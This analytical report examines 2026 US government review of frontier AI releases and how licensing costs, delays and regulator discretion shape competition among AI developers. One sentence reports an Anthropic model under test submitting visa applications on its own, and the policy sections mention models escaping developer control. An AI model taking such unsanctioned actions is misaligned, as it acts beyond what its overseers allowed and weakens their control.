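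The process was also unusual. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses but do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce can therefore impose a license requirement more easily than a company can obtain the license. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

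### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI was the next company to change its plans, though it received no such letter. On June 26, the day of the partial release of Mythos 5, it announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first be available only to customers approved by the administration. There were about 20 such customers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Sam Altman had discussed the release with Lutnick two days before the announcement. OpenAI said that the model did not cross its own threshold for dangerous ability and that government approval of customers should not become "the long-term default". Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for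 American Progress.

OpenAI waited 12 days, less than Fable's 18, and kept selling its existing products throughout. It only had to postpone a model, whereas Anthropic lost one that customers were already using. Companies therefore have good reason to consult the government before a launch, even if they believe it has no legal power to stop them.

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a program that gave selected organizations early use of models with strong hacking abilities. The companies had chosen the members themselves, but by mid-July both lists required the government's approval, according to a CNBC report relayed in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The report relied on two anonymous sources, and the White House replied that participation was voluntary. If the report is accurate, the review affects competition among customers as well as developers,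 because a security company on either list can find and fix flaws for its clients with a tool that its rivals can't buy.

### The August framework

The order had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. They presented the result to leading AI companies at the White House on August 4 but did not publish it. According to people who were briefed, the framework covers closed American models that have state-of-the-art hacking abilities and pose a risk to national security. One source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

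A developer can submit a covered model for up to 30 days, in a form as close as possible to the one it plans to launch. Officials from several agencies review the model in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of access. The developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access during the review. If so, the review would both delay the launch and deprive the laboratory of some use of its best model for its own research. It would also cover some of the model's use inside the company before release, which a license required only at release would miss.

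The framework does not apply equally to all the large developers. Ramkumar (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while SpaceX and Meta might not. The boundary depends on how each company and the White House interpret "state-of-the-art". A company just behind the leaders could therefore release models without review until it caught up. This puts the burden on incumbents rather than challengers, the reverse of the usual fear about licensing.

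Open-weight models made by American companies are exempt, according to Ramkumar. Nolan's sources say only that the framework seems to leave them out, and some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. The exemption helps developers such as Nvidia by sparing them the delay. However, smaller laboratories and makers of open models worry that customers will see reviewed closed models as government-approved and prefer them. Which effect is larger probably depends on the buyer, since a bank or a defense contractor may well want the reassurance of a review, while a startup choosing a cheap model to build on has little reason to care.

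The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds. It covers open-weight models, which nobody can recall after a mistake, while the framework applies to closed models that their makers could withdraw. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most. Open models are only months behind the few closed models at the frontier of hacking ability, which weakens any argument officials could make that the lag justifies the exemption.

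A company that can't read the secret criteria has to ask officials whether its model is covered, and companies that attended the August meeting know more than those that didn't. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal to keep the tests classified but publish a screen, based on computation or capability, so that developers would at least know whether they are under review. When Conner wrote about the framework in mid-October, it was unclear whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

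### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

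The Accord includes Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, which the August framework might not affect, but it gives the government no control over releases, so in that respect it is less like a license than the framework is. It could still become binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving it legal force. If that happened, the six signatories would already have the required staff and auditors, while a newcomer would have to find them.

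In October Trump announced a task force to oversee the field, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. Ferguson, whose agency enforces competition law, now also helps to supervise the largest AI companies. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force instructed laboratories to report incidents and, in language unusual for a voluntary arrangement, warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

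On December 3, the task force met the signatories and the White House announced the Accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, which are meant in part to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the Accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had judged a model safe.

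### How well the label "de facto license" fits

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It says the administration now sets the standards for powerful models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. It describes the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later developer. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, repeated the argument in Lawfare, so the two articles are not independent support. But the label also has defenders with very different politics, such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes most regulation of AI and called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

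The White House says companies take part by choice, and the text of the June order supports this. No law requires a developer to submit a model, and there is no penalty for declining. The government can also point out that OpenAI agreed to a request. The Center for American Progress says it is "certain" that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is very likely, but it does not prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear. OpenAI was already in regular talks with the government and described the limited launch as a short-term step toward wider availability.

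Kessler's testimony is better evidence than any inference about motives. S&P Global reports that when asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, he replied that companies had learned that BIS could restrict a model's spread if they ignored the process set out in the order. Ramkumar reports that industry executives have also said it would be risky to bypass the review, particularly if someone raised a safety concern afterwards. Because an official has described a penalty for skipping the review and companies believe it could be imposed, the review is a de facto license for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The label fits Meta and SpaceX less well, and it does not fit open-weight or biological models at all.

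The review gives a company less protection than an ordinary license. A license holder has written permission for specified activities, and the regulator usually needs grounds and a procedure to revoke it. Passing the review means only that the government has not objected. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government before the launch, but received Lutnick's letter three days after it. The company says it supports a power to block unsafe models if the process is statutory, transparent and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Much of the dispute is therefore about who should hold the power and under what rules, more than about whether it should exist.

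One of the three leading companies could test the White House's description of the review system by releasing a new closed model with state-of-the-art hacking abilities without offering it for review. If the Commerce Department did nothing, the description would be accurate in practice as well as on paper. If the department sent another letter, the company would have strong reason to go to court, and a judge might have to decide whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

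## Compliance costs, delay and the number of firms

Anthropic survived when the Commerce Department kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, but a startup with one product and a few months' cash might not have. To get a license, a developer must spend money to qualify and wait for approval. The expense and the delay often fall on different firms, so they can have opposite effects on competition.

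Most of the cost of compliance is fixed. Safety tests, lawyers and an audit cost roughly the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If they cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $100 million. The small company can't easily pass the cost on to its customers, because they can buy from the large one, whose prices have hardly changed.

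### How a fixed cost changes the number of firms

Economists usually study this question with a free-entry model, in which firms keep entering a market until one more would lose money. The standard version has *n* identical firms selling the same product. The price is *P* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total amount sold, *a* is the price at which nobody would buy, and *b* measures how fast the price falls as sales rise. Each firm pays a fixed cost *F* to enter and then *c* for each unit it sells, and it chooses how much to sell, taking the other firms' sales as given.

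A firm that sells *q* units makes (*P* − *c*)*q* before its fixed cost. One more sale adds the margin, *P* − *c*, but also lowers the price by *b* on the *q* units the firm was already selling. The firm therefore expands until *bq* = *P* − *c*. Identical firms sell *Q* = *nq* in total, which gives

*q* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1)).

Each firm's profit before its fixed cost is then (*a* − *c*)² / (*b*(*n* + 1)²). Entry stops when this profit equals *F*, so the number of firms is

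*n* = (*a* − *c*)/√(*bF*) − 1.

So *n* + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of *F*. Quadrupling the fixed cost halves *n* + 1, and a small percentage rise in *F* lowers it by about half that percentage. The margin is (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1), so customers pay more as firms leave.

Suppose a frontier model costs $2 billion to develop. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for the computation that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and growth in such spending of about threefold a year, which would bring the cost to nearly $4 billion by 2026. Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs suggests that many recent models cost less, so $2 billion is a reasonable round number. A $20 million license raises *F* by 1% and lowers *n* + 1 by about 0.5%, so a market that had room for nine firms now has room for 8.95. In practice, the ninth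 firm leaves only if its profit was less than $20 million.

If a biological model costs $1 million and its license costs another $1 million, the license doubles *F* and lowers *n* + 1 by about 29%. A market that had room for nine firms then has room for six, and the margin rises by 41%.

A real license could cost much more than either of these figures. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) gives average US approval costs of $24 million for a moderate-risk medical device and $75 million for a high-risk one. The table applies the formula to these amounts and some others.

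| Cost of the model | Cost of the license | Fall in *n* + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | 0.5% |
| $2 billion | $75 million | 1.8% |
| $2 billion | $200 million | 4.7% |
| $130 million | $20 million | 6.9% |
| $1 million | $1 million | 29% |
| $1 million | $24 million | 80% |

A license for a frontier model would have to cost about $470 million to lower *n* + 1 by a tenth, so the result for these models doesn't depend much on the exact price. For the $1 million model, a $235,000 license would have the same effect. A $20 million license would have been a more serious barrier in 2023 (fourth row), when a leading model cost about as much to train as Gemini Ultra. As training gets more expensive, the license becomes a smaller part of the cost of entry.

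The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits apply only once a developer has spent $1 billion over 36 months. If an audit and its paperwork cost $5 million a year, they would add at most 1.5% to that spending. The burden would grow if the law required a separate approval for every model. At the recent pace of one frontier release every 49 days, a laboratory that paid $20 million per approval would spend about $150 million a year.

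### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats approval as certain. Suppose instead that a firm must train its model before applying and has an 80% chance of approval, and that a rejected model is worth nothing. The firm will invest only if it expects a profit of *F*/0.8 after approval, which has the same effect as raising *F* by 25%. For the $2 billion model, that increase is $500 million, or 25 times the cost of the license, and *n* + 1 falls by about 11%. This overstates the loss, because a rejected firm could often fix its model and apply again. But the calculation suggests that frontier developers should worry more about unclear standards than about fees.

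Real firms also differ in what they pay. In Rogers's model of medical device approval, firms win approval faster as they gain experience, and they face extra financing costs when approval costs more than they own. A first-time applicant would therefore pay more than *F*, and an experienced one less.

The assumption about pricing is doubtful too. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. They compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with interchangeable products undercut each other until the price falls to *c*. No firm could then recover *F*, and in the long run the market would support only one firm. Several laboratories have stayed in the market because investors expect much larger profits later. The number of frontier developers therefore depends heavily on those expectations, which a $20 million fee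 would barely change.

Licensing might also increase demand. Rogers cites an argument that approval encourages entry by giving the public more confidence in new products. In the formula, greater confidence raises *a*. A 0.5% increase in *a* − *c* would cancel the effect of the license on the frontier model, but the increase would have to be 41% for the biological model. The argument is therefore plausible for chatbots that banks and hospitals want to trust, but hard to believe for a specialized tool with a few hundred expert users.

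Fewer firms can also be more efficient. Each new firm pays *F* again and takes some customers from its rivals, so free entry can produce more firms than a market needs. But with fewer firms, customers pay higher prices and may lose new products. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) gives the example of AT&T, which invented the answering machine while it held the American long-distance telephone monopoly but did not sell it for fear of damaging its own business. He also cites research suggesting that competition increases innovation up to a point, after which profits become too small to fund it.

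### The cost of waiting

A model loses value while it waits for a license. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. At a steady rate, that is about 6% a month, so a developer that waits 30 days to sell a finished model should expect to get about 6% less for it.

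The leading developer has more to lose from delay. Suppose its new model will be better than any rival's for 120 days. This is realistic, since the OECD finds that models stay at the frontier of price and quality for only a few months. A 30-day review uses up a quarter of that lead. If being ahead is worth $2 million a day in extra profit, the review costs the leader $60 million, three times the $20 million license. Its rivals gain, because they face the better model for only 90 days.

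However, this is true only if the rivals don't have to wait too. If every new model spends 30 days in review, the followers also arrive 30 days late and the leader keeps its full 120-day lead. Delay therefore helps followers most when the rules exempt them, as the August framework reportedly does. Even when every firm waits, the leader still loses money, because money tied up in an unsold model earns nothing. At a 10% annual cost of capital, a 30-day delay on a $2 billion model costs about $16 million.

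Fixed costs favor large firms over small ones, while the delay from a review that covers only the best models favors followers over the leader. But followers can be large too. Meta and SpaceX may escape the August framework, and both can easily afford lawyers. A small company gains from the leader's delay if it is exempt, but may be hurt most if it must wait too. A startup that spends $1 million a month on salaries and has six months' cash would use up a sixth of that cash in a 30-day review.

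Medical device makers face a similar problem. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review of EU rules, describes an economic model of how approval times affect development. A patent's term starts when the company files for it, so each month of safety assessment after filing shortens the period of protected sales by a month. In the model, giving makers of high-risk devices up to three more years of protection raises development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%, though that figure depends on the model's assumptions. An AI developer's lead over its rivals is also temporary, and a slow review uses up part of it, but governments cannot extend that lead to compensate as they can with a patent.

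The first company to seek approval can also wait longer than later ones. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that companies pioneering a new kind of medical device in the United States waited 34% longer for approval than those that followed. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies waits of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. By her rough calculation, a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Some earlier research on drugs found the opposite pattern, with regulators treating early entrants better than later ones.

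Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, so unclear rules look like a better explanation for pioneers' longer waits than the difficulty of understanding their technology. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that she also studied nine devices for which the FDA had published guidance on what to submit and how it would judge the evidence. Later applicants' approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Nine devices are a small sample, and the agency may also have got faster with practice. Still, the finding is a reason not to keep the August framework secret, because the first laboratory to submit a new kind of model would have to discover the requirements during its own review.

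### How a threshold affects growing firms

A threshold that exempts small firms leaves their *F* unchanged. These firms may even do better than before, because their larger rivals now have higher costs.

A revenue threshold for licensing can discourage firms from growing past it. Suppose a license costs $2 million a year, every firm with more than $50 million in revenue needs one, and a firm keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. A firm that grows from $50 million to $51 million gains $200,000 in profit but pays $2 million for the license. Its revenue must exceed $60 million before it is better off than it was at $50 million. More generally, a license that costs *K* a year discourages growth over a range of *K*/*m* in revenue above the threshold, where *m* is the share of extra revenue that becomes profit.

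A fast-growing startup will cross that range in a few months and hardly notice it. The threshold matters more to a firm with steady sales, such as a company that licenses a protein-design model to a few dozen drugmakers. That firm might turn customers away or split in two to stay below it. It could also sell itself to a larger company that already has a license, in which case a rule meant to protect small firms would make the market more concentrated.

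AI startups already have reasons to join larger companies. Korinek and Vipra describe a March 2024 deal in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid $650 million to use its technology. A licensing requirement would give startups another reason, though a weaker one than the cost of chips. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by phasing in duties as firms grow, so that earning one more dollar of revenue never triggers $2 million in costs.

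### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It imposed fixed costs on many firms at once, though it isn't a license, since companies don't need a regulator's permission before they handle personal data. Companies had to document how they used data, let users see and delete it, and in many cases appoint a data protection officer. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. For a company with less than €500 million in revenue, the maximum is therefore €20 million, which could be more than the company earns in a year.

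*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR took effect, over a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The study also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it.

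Most of the apps that left had few users, so consumers lost little. They lost more from the new apps that were never released. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of new apps also prevents many that would have done well. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly the same proportion as the total. They estimate that in the long run the law reduces the value consumers get from apps by about a third. The estimate excludes the benefits of privacy and relies on a model of how easily users switch between apps.

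It is difficult to tell how much of this the law caused, because it applied to any developer with European users and left almost no unaffected developers for comparison. Janßen and colleagues point out that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policy is an unlikely explanation. A general slowdown in the app business could still account for part of the fall. The law also reduced revenue by restricting targeted advertising, which an AI license would not do. The study is most relevant to cheap products from tiny firms, as in the $1 million example, and has little bearing on companies that spend billions.

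Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) found a different way for regulation to favor large firms in *Privacy & market concentration*. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using software that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which companies supplied each site with services such as advertising, video hosting and visitor counts. One week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, sites were using 15% fewer suppliers, and the supplier market had become 17% more concentrated. Most of the increase in concentration came from the larger shares of Google and Facebook.

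The small suppliers lost business because a website that shares data with a careless supplier takes on legal risk, so many sites dropped them and kept the best-known ones. An AI license could similarly lead hospitals and banks to choose well-known suppliers, even if every supplier they considered had a license.

The change was mostly temporary. By the end of 2018 both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. There, websites still used 6% fewer suppliers, and concentration was 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues note that regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have become less cautious when they saw no penalties. A license that a government enforced might have more lasting effects. Johnson and colleagues also warn that the use of such services had been growing for years,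 which makes the later figures harder to interpret than those for the first week.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Medical devices are a closer match, because most of them need approval before sale. The FDA sorts them into three classes. High-risk devices in Class III generally need clinical trials. Makers of Class II devices must show that their device is similar to one already on the market, and makers of Class I devices mostly just register. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, as it did with some soft contact lenses in 1994. Rogers compared the types the FDA moved with similar types it didn't.

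After medical devices moved from Class III to Class II, the number of firms entering with their first device rose tenfold, while entry by firms that already had approved devices of another type rose fourfold. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, first-time entry rose by 200%, and entry by established firms did not change. Prices of medical procedures that used these Class I devices fell by 25%. Innovation increased most among small firms and firms with little FDA experience, which supports the idea that approval rules protect incumbents.

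These effects are larger than the entry formula predicts. In the formula, cutting the approval cost from $75 million to $24 million raises *n* + 1 by at most 77%, and by less if firms have other fixed costs. The comparison is rough, since Rogers counts the firms entering each year and the formula gives the number of firms in the market. But it suggests that delay, financing and inexperience matter as well as the approval cost.

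Rogers found no significant increase in deaths and serious injuries. Safety improved for devices that moved to Class I, possibly because their manufacturers lost the protection from lawsuits that FDA approval had given them. The improvement was greatest among large firms, which fits this explanation because a small firm can escape a big claim through bankruptcy.

This result doesn't show that frontier AI would be just as safe without a license. The FDA moved these devices because years of use had shown that they were fairly safe, and a new frontier model has no such record. Lawsuits also deter catastrophes less than they deter faulty ventilator tubes. Rogers's result is more relevant to older models. A regulator that licensed new models could drop the requirement once they had a good safety record, and small firms would probably benefit most.

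### Would frontier AI become a monopoly anyway?

The number of firms might fall even if governments did nothing. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Training is expensive, but each additional answer costs very little, so the average cost per answer falls as a firm gains customers. Two firms that each train a $2 billion model to do the same work spend $2 billion more than one firm would. The early leader also has better access to scarce chips, data and engineers. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models, which are cheaper and which more people can build.

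When the paper was first written, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By the paper's 2024 revision, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and users comparing the best model with the fourth-best preferred the best model's answer only about 58% of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three 17 months after he founded it. The OECD's figures show that competition continued to grow. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight over about three years.

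The prediction of monopoly has been wrong so far, but the economic reasons for it remain. Korinek and Vipra still see a tendency toward concentration, and xAI's rise shows only that the market is open to someone who can spend billions. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow. The five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026. The OECD also lists AI systems that help improve themselves among the things that could make a lead permanent.

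A license's effect on the number of firms is hard to isolate because the cost of chips can also reduce that number. If only three frontier developers remained five years after Congress passed a licensing law, the cost of chips might explain most of the decline. By the entry model's figures, a $20 million license would explain very little of it. Vipra and Korinek also argue that concentration strengthens the case for regulation, because customers with few alternatives can't punish a supplier for poor quality. They add that a dominant firm may be under less pressure to rush out unsafe products but would also have more opportunity to capture its regulator.

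A license could still strengthen the advantages that large developers already have. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predict a concentrated market because incumbents control six things that newcomers need besides a good model, including computing power, private data, and safety and governance procedures. A startup can now sell its model without a safety department, but under a license it would have to build one first or rent a model from a company that had one. The economists expect most newcomers to build applications on other companies' models anyway, and a license that covered mid-sized developers would push more of them to do so.

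The danger to competition is therefore greatest among developers behind the frontier. According to the OECD, open-source models have put pressure on incumbents' prices and made customers less dependent on a few suppliers. Many developers of these models spend far less than $2 billion, so a licensing requirement that OpenAI could easily meet could stop them unless a threshold exempted them.

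## Influence over the rules and unequal treatment of firms

Even a cheap license can distort competition if one company helps write its terms, which economists call regulatory capture, or if officials apply it more leniently to one company than to another. Such unequal treatment comes from discretion, officials' freedom to decide each case without a published rule.

### How a firm can gain from regulation

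George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake will pay for lobbying, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars won't. AI firms also know more than the officials. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers without expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate, so incumbents often end up writing the rules.

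Steven Salop and David Scheffman made a narrower prediction in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule raises its rivals' costs by enough. In the market of *n* firms used earlier to study entry, suppose a rule adds *x* to the cost of each unit the leader sells and *y* to the cost of each unit its rivals sell. The leader then sells

*q* = (*a* − *c* + (*n* − 1)*y* − *nx*) / (*b*(*n* + 1)),

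so it gains when (*n* − 1)*y* > *nx*. With two firms, the rival's cost must rise more than twice as much as the leader's. With nine, it only has to rise 12.5% more.

A fixed cost helps the leader only if it drives a rival out, but then the gain is large. If nine firms each earn just enough to recover $2 billion in costs, the exit of one raises each remaining firm's earnings by about $470 million. A firm would willingly pay $20 million for a license that had this effect. The motive for capture can therefore be strong even where the license is unlikely to drive any firm out.

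### What the companies asked for

OpenAI's request for licensing in 2023 fits the theory, but other rich companies took different positions. Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred oversight by existing agencies, each in its own field, to a single AI regulator. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to capture the regulator. The venture investor Marc Andreessen warned that some AI executives stood to profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers.

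These companies' businesses explain their disagreement better than the cost of a license, which all of them could have afforded. Meta was giving away model weights, which would have been hard to do under a license with continuing duties. Venture investors own startups. Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer, so it loses sales if developers are fewer or harder to reach. When the Biden administration put forward a plan in January 2025 to license chip exports worldwide, Nvidia called it misguided.

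California's SB 1047 was a better test than these statements because it came close to becoming law. The 2024 bill mainly covered models that exceeded a computation threshold and cost over $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. After amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The leading firms had a clear reason to oppose the bill, which would have applied to them and exempted smaller rivals. But a threshold doesn't fully protect a small firm whose supplier is above it. Andreessen's firm also opposed the bill, though most of its startups would have been exempt, partly because it thought developers such as Meta might stop releasing the open models that startups build on.

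OpenAI's record also shows how easily a company can support regulation in general terms. It asked for licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and wanted light regulation in 2025. In June 2026 it published a policy paper on frontier AI, and an executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. A review from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the obligations the paper appears to list are a sequence that depends on unstated earlier steps. A company can sincerely support such a plan while expecting not to have to comply for years.

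Anthropic's case is harder to judge. When the company endorsed California's disclosure law, SB 53, in 2025, it argued that laboratories might otherwise cut back their safety programs to compete. In the formula, a company that already pays for safety tests has an *x* close to zero, so a law that makes its rivals pay too will help it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic that October of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. But a company that simply wanted safer models would also have endorsed the law, so the endorsement doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive.

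Dario Amodei's opposition to a federal freeze on state AI rules does not disprove the charge that Anthropic seeks rules that favor it. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes a June 2025 essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for federal transparency rules instead of a ten-year freeze. The freeze would have saved Anthropic some costs, but it would have saved less careful rivals more. Anthropic's request for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is better evidence against the charge, because the company expects that threshold to affect its own models more than those of most rivals.

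Anthropic has not captured Congress. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, criticizes Amodei for repeatedly asking the government to apply his proposals to every frontier company, but adds that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

The companies have had more success in shaping the process. Industry objections helped shorten the government's review window, and a handful of companies have seen the outline of the August framework, which the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to obtain, according to IAPP. Semafor reports that laboratories and advocacy groups were commenting on a Senate AI safety bill before its text was public. In October 2026, disagreements with Anthropic put that bill on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). So far, this looks more like Stigler's theory than Salop and Scheffman's, because the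 known results (shorter reviews, early information and delay) suit the large developers as a group, and there is little sign of a rule designed to keep small firms out.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the policy framework Anthropic had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the framework called for government power to block dangerous models. The framework would also have left state AI rules in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous, according to Quartz (2026).

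The draft would bind frontier developers generally, not just Anthropic. It would require them to have independent evaluators assess their models and practices for catastrophic risk. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could accept payment from the developer, as long as it didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk they found.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a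 model.

Safety advocates objected most to the part of Anthropic's draft that would make the Department of Commerce win in court before it could stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that under Anthropic's draft the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

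The other main weakness was that evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would also override the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

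The draft looks like a mild barrier to competitors, partly for the same reasons that make it weak on safety. Cheap audits and a single national rule would help small laboratories at least as much as large ones. Anthropic would mainly gain protection from the government. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious administration. That explains the court requirement well, but not why nobody could set standards for evaluators under the draft.

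Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see the framework in legislative language and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants enacted. He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states could set standards for evaluators. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and might need to be reconsidered. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the legal standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said the draft would not replace export controls, which seems to conflict with Stanciuc's account that no other official could suspend a model.

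Mowshowitz replied that going to court first suits ordinary dangers, where mistakes can be corrected, but that mistakes with frontier AI may not be correctable. He also noted that even American workplace-safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notice to the employer. An emergency order that takes effect immediately and goes before a judge within days would meet both concerns better than either bill does.

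On December 7, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that he had not read the legislative text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). A week earlier, he had published five principles for AI legislation. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, have shown more interest in such a law (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

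### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's fear of the executive branch came from a dispute with the Defense Department over its model Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

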